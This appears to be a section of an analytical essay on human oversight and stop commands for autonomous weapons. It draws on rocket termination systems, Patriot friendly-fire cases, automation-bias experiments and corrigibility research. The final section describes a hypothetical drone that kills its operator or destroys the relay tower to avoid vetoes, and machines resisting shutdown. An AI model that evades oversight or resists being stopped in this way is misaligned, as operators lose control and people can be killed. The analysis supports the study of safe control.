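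*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The Insider, another outlet that summarised the investigation, adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target. If it did explode short, the software probably never selected the three people it killed. A stop command would not have helped them much, since the person who could have sent it had presumably chosen the petrol station as the target.

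Ukraine is testing similar systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, though Meduza reported no known deaths from them. Ukraine's rules are meant to prevent such killings, but accounts of the rules differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack, while Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people at that stage. The second, narrower ban fits better with the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units already use. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with drone companies.

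Front-line units have strong reasons to want more autonomy. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and many units are at little more than half strength. The commanders quoted in The Cipher Brief talk about saving soldiers ("Robots do not bleed", said one) rather than about who should approve a shot, so their remarks are poor evidence of what units think about human control. What the units do is better evidence. They rarely use full autonomy, and most systems keep an operator in or on the loop, with software to help in the last stretch of flight or to fly through jamming. If drones already chose targets as well as people do, units this short of operators would have a strong incentive to let them.

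### The kill switch on a test range

The best-engineered kill switches are the flight termination systems on rockets and missiles at test ranges, which end the flight of a vehicle that threatens people on the ground. The American test ranges jointly set the rules for these systems in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025).

A safety officer on the ground follows the rocket using tracking data and has a transmitter. The rocket carries antennas, receivers, batteries, arming devices and usually an explosive charge that breaks open its motor or fuel tank. The officer sends an "arm" command and then a "terminate" command. The receiver passes these directly to the arming devices, so a fault in the rocket's guidance computer cannot block them. Builders install most of the equipment twice, with separate cables and power, and place the two sets as far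 apart as they can. Once termination begins, nobody can reverse it. Most launch ranges accept a quarter-second delay between command and action.

The Range Commanders Council requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing this by flight tests alone would take 2,995 tests without a failure, the same number as for a weapon, and no rocket programme could afford that many. The council instead treats the requirement as met if builders follow its design rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight, so the figure is an engineering prediction rather than a measured success rate.

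American rules for space launches, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), apply the same figure of 0.999 separately to the equipment on the rocket and the command system on the ground. If each only just reached that figure, both would work at the same time about 99.8% of the time. CustomsMobile's 2026 copy of the rules also requires that no single failure in the ground system block a termination command or send an unwanted one.

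Ranges can also treat a lost signal as a reason to stop. The ground station sends a continuous signal, and if the receiver loses it for longer than a set time, the system destroys the rocket. To keep one faulty receiver from destroying a healthy rocket, engineers can connect two so that neither acts until both have detected a failure. The system will still destroy some healthy rockets, and the rocket's owner has to accept that risk in advance.

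Newer systems can end a flight without the officer's command. An autonomous flight termination unit compares the rocket's path with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses a limit, behaves erratically or breaks up. The unit needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, and neither may drop out for more than three seconds. The council lets such a unit replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The US Navy has considered the idea for test firings of submarine-launched missiles, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*.

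Much of this engineering would work on a weapon. A drone could carry a second receiver with its own battery, wired directly to the motors or the fuze so that it could override the main computer. On a large drone, the extra weight and cost would be modest. Full duplication makes little sense on a one-way drone that costs $400, but a cheaper backup might. Spaceflight has a precedent in the "reduced reliability" class of flight safety system, which the Federal Register (2025) describes alongside the highly reliable class.

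Conditions on a test range differ from those in combat. Nobody jams a range, and the council even publishes the three radio frequencies that its members commonly use for termination. The 0.999 figure accounts for broken equipment but not for enemy jamming. A lost signal on a range probably means that something has broken, so destroying the rocket is sensible, but near the front in Ukraine it may only mean that a jammer is on. Ranges can also clear people from the area where debris will fall, which an army cannot do in an enemy town.

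An autonomous termination unit doesn't need the link, but a weapon that used one would need tracking that did not depend on satellite navigation. The unit can act only on things that engineers can measure and set limits for in advance, such as position and speed. At the river crossing, the drones stayed inside their patrol area and flew as they should, so a termination unit on board would not have stopped the attack on the villagers' trucks.

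## How much happens before a stop takes effect

Even a stop command that gets through arrives after the mistake has begun, and the weapon may keep attacking until then. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do before a person regains control. That harm depends on the weapon's armament and surroundings as well as the delay, so two weapons that make mistakes equally often can carry very different risks.

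Scharre compares three weapons, supposing that each has the same faulty radar seeker. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find one, but it can strike only once. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

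### The delay formula

Scharre gives no formula, but the idea is easy to write as one:

wrong engagements = number of weapons × engagement rate × (time to detect + decide + transmit + take effect)

Suppose 20 drones share a fault that makes every attack wrong, and each attacks once every 30 seconds. The operator takes 60 seconds to notice and 25 to decide. The command takes one second to arrive, and the drones take four to break off. The total delay is 90 seconds:

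20 × (1/30) × 90 = 60 wrong engagements

Changing one thing at a time gives very different results.

| Change | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The command arrives in 0.1 seconds instead of 1 | 59.4 |
| The drones break off in 1 second instead of 4 | 58 |
| The operator notices in 30 seconds instead of 60 | 40 |
| The commander launches 10 drones instead of 20 | 30 |
| Each drone carries only one shot | 20 |
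| Each drone attacks at most once every five minutes | 6 |

A faster radio barely helps, because the human steps take 85 of the 90 seconds. The engagement rate is the term an engineer can change most, since a few lines of code can cut it tenfold before launch, but the drones then also attack real targets more slowly.

Slowing the attacks helps a little less than the table suggests if the operator has to see several wrong attacks before realising something is wrong. At the original rate, the fleet makes three attacks in 4.5 seconds. At the slower rate, three attacks take 45 seconds, and the extra delay raises the total from six attacks to about nine.

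The 85 seconds may also be too short. Scharre writes that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They had plenty of alarms, but a repair tag hid one indicator light and another light had failed.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a similar problem at a stockbroker on August 1, 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of Knight's eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

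Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could halt the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average pace, it would have passed the limit in about one second, so an automatic halt at the limit would have acted before anyone understood what was happening.

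### Nine deaths at Lohatla

Some accidents are over before anyone can stop them. On October 12, 2007, South African soldiers were training with eight 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The twin-barrelled guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart. The defence minister described the accident in a statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells along the line. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

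An early press report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), said that a "computer gremlin" took over the gun and made it spin through a full circle and empty its magazines while an officer tried to shut it down. But Lekota said that the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position. The gun was not selecting targets, so the accident did not involve a weapon operating autonomously.

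People still disputed whether software had played a part. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns, told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He had watched a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. A military board of inquiry disagreed. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure abroad.

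*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also ruled out software. Young replied that there must have been negligence, because the gun seemed to lack end-stops, which are blocks that keep it from turning outside a set arc. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition politician raised a similar question and demanded the board's full report. The sheared pins are good evidence for the mechanical explanation, but they do not explain why nothing else held the gun in place.

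A stop button would probably have saved few people, if any, because the burst was so short. Lekota said it lasted under a second, the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht said the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. At the 550 rounds a minute that Hosken and colleagues reported, one barrel fires about nine shells a second, so it could fire only one in an eighth of a second and would need about two seconds to fire 15 to 20.

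Even if the burst lasted two seconds, somebody would have had to notice the gun swinging towards them and reach the button. If that took 1.5 seconds, the barrel would already have fired about 14 shells. The button might also have stopped the firing but not the swing, because the broken part was mechanical. An end-stop would have blocked the gun before it pointed at the next crew, without anyone having to react.

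### A veto measured in seconds

Missile defences leave people little more time, even when everything works. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches five metres above the waves at 900 metres a second, between two and three times the speed of sound. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 km, or 31 seconds, from the ship.

The ship has 25 seconds if it is to hit the missile at least 5 km away. The radar may need five of these to confirm the track, and an interceptor as fast as the missile needs almost six to fly out. That leaves a little under 15 seconds for a person to object. If 20 missiles arrive together, the person has less than three-quarters of a second for each. A gun that engages only in the last 2 km has about two seconds in total.

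Scharre writes that at least 30 countries have defensive systems with an on-the-loop mode, because a mass attack could overwhelm the operators. In a heavy attack, supervision then means deciding when to switch the automatic mode on, setting its limits, and switching it off after something goes wrong, which is often too late to prevent the first mistake but may prevent later ones.

This is roughly what happened with the Patriot in Iraq in 2003. After a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew, the army put its Patriots on standby. Nine days later, one battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired, and the interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Standby had kept the weapon from firing only until an operator ended it without realising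 what would follow. Still, Scharre credits the operators with keeping two accidents from becoming many more in a campaign with sixty deployed batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties.

Where there is slightly more time, a person can approve each shot if the machine handles most of the other steps. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off limits. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the area is clear, and presses a button to let the gun fire.

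For faster systems, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders make decisions in advance, when they have time to think. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide for themselves. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" for a weapon after studying its behaviour in simulations slowed to human speed, where they could spend an hour working through a two-second engagement. This is a better use of human judgement than a veto that nobody has time to use, but it covers only the situations that the commanders thought to simulate.

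The need for speed also depends on the target. Scharre points out that people on foot approach far more slowly than missiles, so a defender loses very little by asking an operator before firing at them. Today's supervised systems mostly protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, attack objects rather than people, and have operators close enough to disable them by hand. An army that gave a roaming drone the same freedom would lose most of those safeguards.

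### How an error spreads through a swarm

A fault shared by every copy of a program can make a whole fleet fail at once, as with the program guarding 100 roads. The members of a swarm exchange information and divide up the work, so a mistake can also start in one drone and spread to others.

Suppose two drones observe a truck that is equally likely to be military or civilian. Each drone's observation is four times as likely if the truck is military, so either observation alone raises the probability that it is military to 80%. If the observations are independent, together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second drone has only repeated the first one's report, the probability is still 80%. A swarm that counts the repeated report as a second sighting will calculate 94%, and will attack if its threshold is 90%. Drones that exchange messages several times a second can reach that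 threshold long before an operator notices anything odd.

Engineers can prevent this error by labelling each report with the sensor it came from. They also have to decide what a stop command applies to. Many swarms reassign a task when the drone doing it drops out, which is useful if the enemy shoots that drone down. At the river crossing, the operator might stop the nearest drone in time, but the swarm might then count the truck as an unfinished task and send the next drone. The operator therefore needs a command that removes the target from every drone's list, or one that stops all eight drones.

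Scharre uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "tightly coupled" for systems in which one failure quickly causes another, with little slack to absorb it. Requiring a person to approve each engagement adds slack, because that person, whom Scharre compares to a circuit breaker, must agree before a wrong attack can lead to a second one.

### Flash wars and the flash crash

Opposing weapons can also trigger each other to fire. Suppose two armies have drones along a border, and each side's software answers every shot with two shots five seconds later. One drone mistakes a flare for an attack and fires once. After 30 seconds, the two sides have fired a total of 127 shots. After 60 seconds, the total is 8,191, if their ammunition lasts.

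The delay formula assumes a constant rate, so halving the delay halves the harm. In this exchange, however, the rate of fire rises, and stopping after 30 seconds instead of 60 prevents 98% of the shots. Scharre calls a conflict that escalates out of human control in this way a "flash war". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law makes the more general point that responses that each seem rational can add up to a catastrophe.

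The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Regulators traced the crash to a program that sold a very large holding unusually fast, and found that high-speed trading programs then drove prices down further. Scharre notes that others dispute this account. American prosecutors later charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers have pointed to several causes acting together.

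An automatic pause in trading seems to have helped end the crash. The E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010). The drop triggered a five-second halt at the exchange, during which traders could enter or cancel orders but not complete trades. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) reports that the halt came at exactly the day's lowest price. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave buyers time to return.

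CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing fits its account. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program continued for almost six minutes after the pause while prices rose. The recovery therefore did not depend on stopping the program. The pause covered only futures, so it did not protect individual shares, where buyers were disappearing at about the same time.

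The crash is good evidence that automated systems can produce a result nobody wanted, faster than people can respond, and that a very short pause can sometimes stop the process. It is weaker evidence about war. Buyers came back because shares had become cheap, and a pause in a battle gives neither side a similar reason to make peace. Exchanges can also cancel clearly mistaken trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike.

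Distance also slows some wars, because ships and armoured brigades take hours to move, which gives leaders time to intervene. A flash war is more plausible between drones already in range of each other, or in cyberspace.

### No referee between enemies

A stock exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, but in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Neither army controls the other's weapons, and the side that stops first may be destroyed.

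One reply is that enemies can agree on some rules beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. It also cites the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping nuclear weapons under human control as evidence that rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

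Such agreements could keep drones further apart or stop a clash from escalating to nuclear weapons, but they would do little once shooting had begun. Scharre gives the example of the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington but would have had little reason to believe an American denial.

Scharre argues that each military must build its own fail-safes. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* similarly proposes "human circuit breakers", people who can halt an autonomous system when it begins to fail. An army can limit its own fire without the enemy's consent, just as Knight Capital could have limited its own orders without a referee.

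In the border example, suppose one side changes its software to fire one shot for every three it receives, while the other still fires two for one. Each full exchange is then two-thirds the size of the last, so the fighting dies out. The side that made the change must take more fire than it returns. If the enemy is attacking on purpose, restraint will not end the fight, and the software cannot easily tell a deliberate attack from an accident in the first few seconds.

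## Whether operators notice errors and intervene

An operator has to recognise a wrong attack before they can stop it. At the river crossing, the drones are working as designed, so no alarm sounds and the operator has to spot the villagers without any prompt.

### What a good veto requires

An operator supervising a weapon needs to know its current state, including which targets it might attack and whether it will fire without approval. The operator also has to notice mistakes, usually by comparing the weapon's output with other evidence, such as video or a radio call from a nearby unit. When the two conflict, the operator must be willing to trust the other evidence, even though the weapon has usually been right.

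Long watches make mistakes harder to notice. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Air-defence crews may watch for weeks before anything happens. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an American general asking how to keep such crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

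Even an attentive operator may defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The operator at the crossing risks the second mistake. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

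Making a weapon more accurate can therefore make its operator worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target 10% of the time and its operator catches 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of attacks go wrong. If engineers cut the weapon's error rate to 1% and the operator, now more trusting, catches only 20% of the mistakes, the share of attacks that go wrong falls to 0.8%. But the army now depends almost entirely on the weapon's accuracy, and the operator will be little help if an enemy learns to fool the weapon.

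### The Tornado

The Patriot can fire automatically or, in its semi-automatic mode, only with an operator's approval. Hawley, an army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile defence built for nuclear war. Patriots operate in more cluttered skies, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. In 1992, Hawley warned the army against relying on the automatic mode, without success.

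On the night of March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

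The ministry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. It does not name the engagement mode, but it says the crew launched the missile.

The crew had almost nothing to check the display against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of identification code. The battery had not loaded one of them, and the Tornado's equipment for the other had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that the crew would have been more likely to override the classification if they had known more. For example, they did not know that the Tornado was flying with a second aircraft, whose identification equipment worked.

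A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. It thought the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than just the known threat from Iraq. Crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had little training in identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the display had been right, waiting could have killed them. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

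### The F/A-18

Hawley thinks commanders put the Patriots on standby after the Tornado's loss because they wanted a second look before the system fired. Standby gave them that chance, but it also made the system's state harder to understand. On April 2, crews at two batteries and a command centre in central Iraq believed they were tracking an Iraqi missile. The centre's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", which amounted to an order to fire because the system was still in automatic mode. By Hawley's account, the director either did not know this or forgot it. The interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier.

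Accounts differ about what the radars had detected. Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that Central Command concluded the operators had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. Central Command also found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". If the same interference or software flaw produced both reports, the second added little evidence, like the repeated sighting in the drone swarm.

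An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command found violations of launch procedure. The same article cites White's father as saying that the missiles reached the aircraft less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. If so, the board expected the director to recognise and correct the mistake within those few seconds.

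The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole, and *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises its findings. Patriots had successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for each of those missiles, and the panel saw no need for such heavy automation in those conditions. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriots' engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

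More control would have helped only if the operators could use it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

### Experiments on automation bias

The shootdowns show that people can defer to a machine that is wrong, but not how often they do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds, then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, they received a suggestion from an AI algorithm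 or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, harder pictures raised this rate by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7. Each practice round a participant had got right lowered it by 1.1 points. Reliance on the AI rose with participants' background in AI up to about the average level, then fell.

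Changing an answer can be sensible, since the advice was often right. To separate good changes from bad ones, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer. After adjustment for AI background, skill at the task and other differences, cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

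Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish this, partly because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the adjustment for skill may not fully account for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion, or distrust of a trustworthy machine. The figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, almost the total number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44, or about 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

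Neither experiment tested vigilance. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and no participant had to notice an error unprompted, as the operator at the crossing must. People who rarely defer in a short test may defer more often during a long night of watching eight screens.

### Choices the machine has already framed

In these experiments, every participant could look at the picture. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) is about systems that also choose what the human sees. Its concern is limited to language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where lives are at stake.

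Suppose a commander asks such an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent can send a drone for a closer look without asking anyone. It can interpret conflicting reports, break the task into smaller ones and change their order as the situation develops. If its memory records that shade from trees changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time, it might accept a less certain match this time. The commander may see only the result, which is one truck and a probability.

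Davidovic argues that human judgment should be a main part of the explanation for why an attack happened. The choice of which data to collect, trust and pass on often explains why one target was hit and not another, so if an agent makes those choices, the human's approval explains very little. Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out the video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor formally decides to charge an innocent person, but the officer has largely determined that decision.

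Davidovic argues that human judgment during design and testing is not enough, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals and adapts to what it remembers can end up too far from what its developers or commander intended. Davidovic also thinks that monitoring the agent as it works would require a second AI system, because the agent handles too much data too quickly for a person to follow. The second system would also have to interpret what it monitored.

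The argument is persuasive where the operator sees only the agent's summary, but it also applies to systems without language models. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced a choice framed by a computer that used fixed criteria. Language models extend the problem to many more decisions.

Commanders have also always relied on other people to choose what they see. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised them to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped, though he opposes letting one make the decision. A commander can ask snipers what they saw, but can check an AI agent's account only if the agent keeps the original images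 and reports accessible and someone has time to look at them.

### Training, displays and time

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, but is more hopeful about what armies can do. Armies have more control than most companies over who uses a system, how those people train and what procedures they follow. The West Point results fit this view but don't prove it.

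Displays can also help operators catch errors, and research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective designs encourage users to verify an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A console at the river crossing could ask the operator to identify the people in the truck before showing the drone's classification. A Patriot console could have warned the tactical director that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The crew that shot down the Tornado, however, mainly needed information from outside the battery, which no screen redesign could have supplied.

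Checking for errors takes time, and armies often buy AI to save time. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps identify targets, to attack thousands of targets in Iran. Information that used to take hours or days reached commanders in minutes. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day can spend 48 minutes on each target if the system proposes 100 a day, but less than five minutes if it proposes 1,000. If an army uses the time it saves to attack more targets, its reviewers gain no time for checking.

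Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing was probably the one announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). The warning was about approval as armies now practise it, so slower reviews with better information might still work. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about how they use AI in targeting and how they protect civilians from it.

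Davidovic's proposals overlap with this more hopeful view. They include new ways of testing agents and people together, and keeping some of an agent's controls outside the language model. But Davidovic would stop counting human approval as a safeguard where the human cannot exercise real judgment. That seems right, because even an operator trained to check the evidence cannot check what the agent never displayed.

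### When the override is the mistake

People can also override a machine when it is right. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. For some tasks, it is safest not to intervene. Kahn says the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

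Mistaken overrides become a larger share of all overrides as machines improve. Suppose a weapon is wrong in 100 of 100,000 engagements. Its operator catches 90% of the wrong ones but also stops 5% of the right ones by mistake:

correct vetoes = 0.90 × 100 = 90

mistaken vetoes = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

Fewer than one veto in 50 is correct, so the army gives up about 55 good engagements for each wrong one it prevents. That loss may be acceptable for a drone hunting trucks, which can usually wait for another chance, but it would be far too high for a ship under missile attack. If the weapon is wrong as often as the Patriots were in 2003 (2 of 11 engagements), about 80% of the same operator's vetoes are correct. An operator's error rate also affects whether a machine that pursues a goal has reason to defer to the operator.

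Operators who break the rules to override a system are sometimes right. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty chose not to report the missiles his computers showed. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp use this case to argue that people need a way to intervene again in an autonomous weapon's decisions. They expect operators to hesitate, because anyone who disagrees with a system that is usually right will doubt their own judgment.

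Jensen and Sharp would hold people responsible for an unjustified override that makes things worse, but not for one that was reasonable in the circumstances, whatever its result. This is fair in principle but hard to apply, since investigators know how events turned out and the operator did not. The threat of punishment could also make operators more hesitant to intervene. Doing nothing will be safer for their careers if an army excuses people who follow a machine's error but punishes those who override a correct decision.

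The responsibility also extends beyond the operator. Jensen and Sharp argue that commanders cannot answer for an errant weapon they had no way to turn off. Hawley blames the Patriot accidents more on the army than on its crews, because the army trusted the system naively and had not prepared people to supervise it. After the shooting in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it. He could say this partly because he knew what he had decided and why. An operator who approved an agent's recommendation might not know, so investigators would need a record of what the display showed, what the agent left out and how long the operator had to decide.

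## Why a goal-directed machine might resist being stopped

Even if the operator notices a mistake and the stop command reaches the weapon, the command works only if the weapon carries it out. A machine that plans ahead to reach a goal may have a reason not to, because stopping usually keeps it from reaching that goal.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference a scenario in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike, but the drone's training had rewarded it for destroying sites. When the operator vetoed strikes, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained to lose points for doing so, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the vetoes. Hamilton later said he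 had misspoken, and that the scenario was a thought experiment, not a simulation the Air Force had run.

None of this had happened. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation and that Hamilton said he had misspoken. In a correction quoted in TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, he described the story as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He still called the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but it does contain an argument for why a goal-directed machine might resist being stopped.

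Suppose the drone earns one point for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator would veto three of the strikes. The drone scores 7 if it obeys and 10 if it kills the operator first. A penalty of 5 points for killing the operator cuts the second score to 5, so obeying scores higher. But the drone can still score 10 by destroying the radio tower that relays the vetoes. If the trainers penalise that too, flying behind a hill that blocks the radio may work just as well.

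Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already objected to penalties of this kind. A penalty leaves the machine with the same reason to get around its operators, and rewards it for finding a method that the penalty's wording does not cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a machine that never searches for such methods, even when a search seems sure to fail.

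### What the argument assumes

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine only needs to pick whichever action leads to the highest expected score to have this tendency, even without a survival instinct or a fear of death.

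A weapon's goal is to finish its mission, which is different from surviving. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it succeeds, but it would still lose its whole score if a command stopped it ten seconds before impact.

The argument makes four assumptions about the machine:

1. It chooses actions by predicting their consequences.
2. Its goal gives no weight to the operator's wishes.
3. Its model of the world includes the operator or the radio link as something that affects its score.
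4. It can do something about them.

The Harpy does not fit this description, since its seeker homes in on radar signals and has no model of an operator. Soares and colleagues agree that simple machines are easy to stop. They expect trouble only from machines capable enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or misleading their programmers. A language-model agent that controls a drone's autopilot and radio could fit the description much better, because it can reason about its operator in words.

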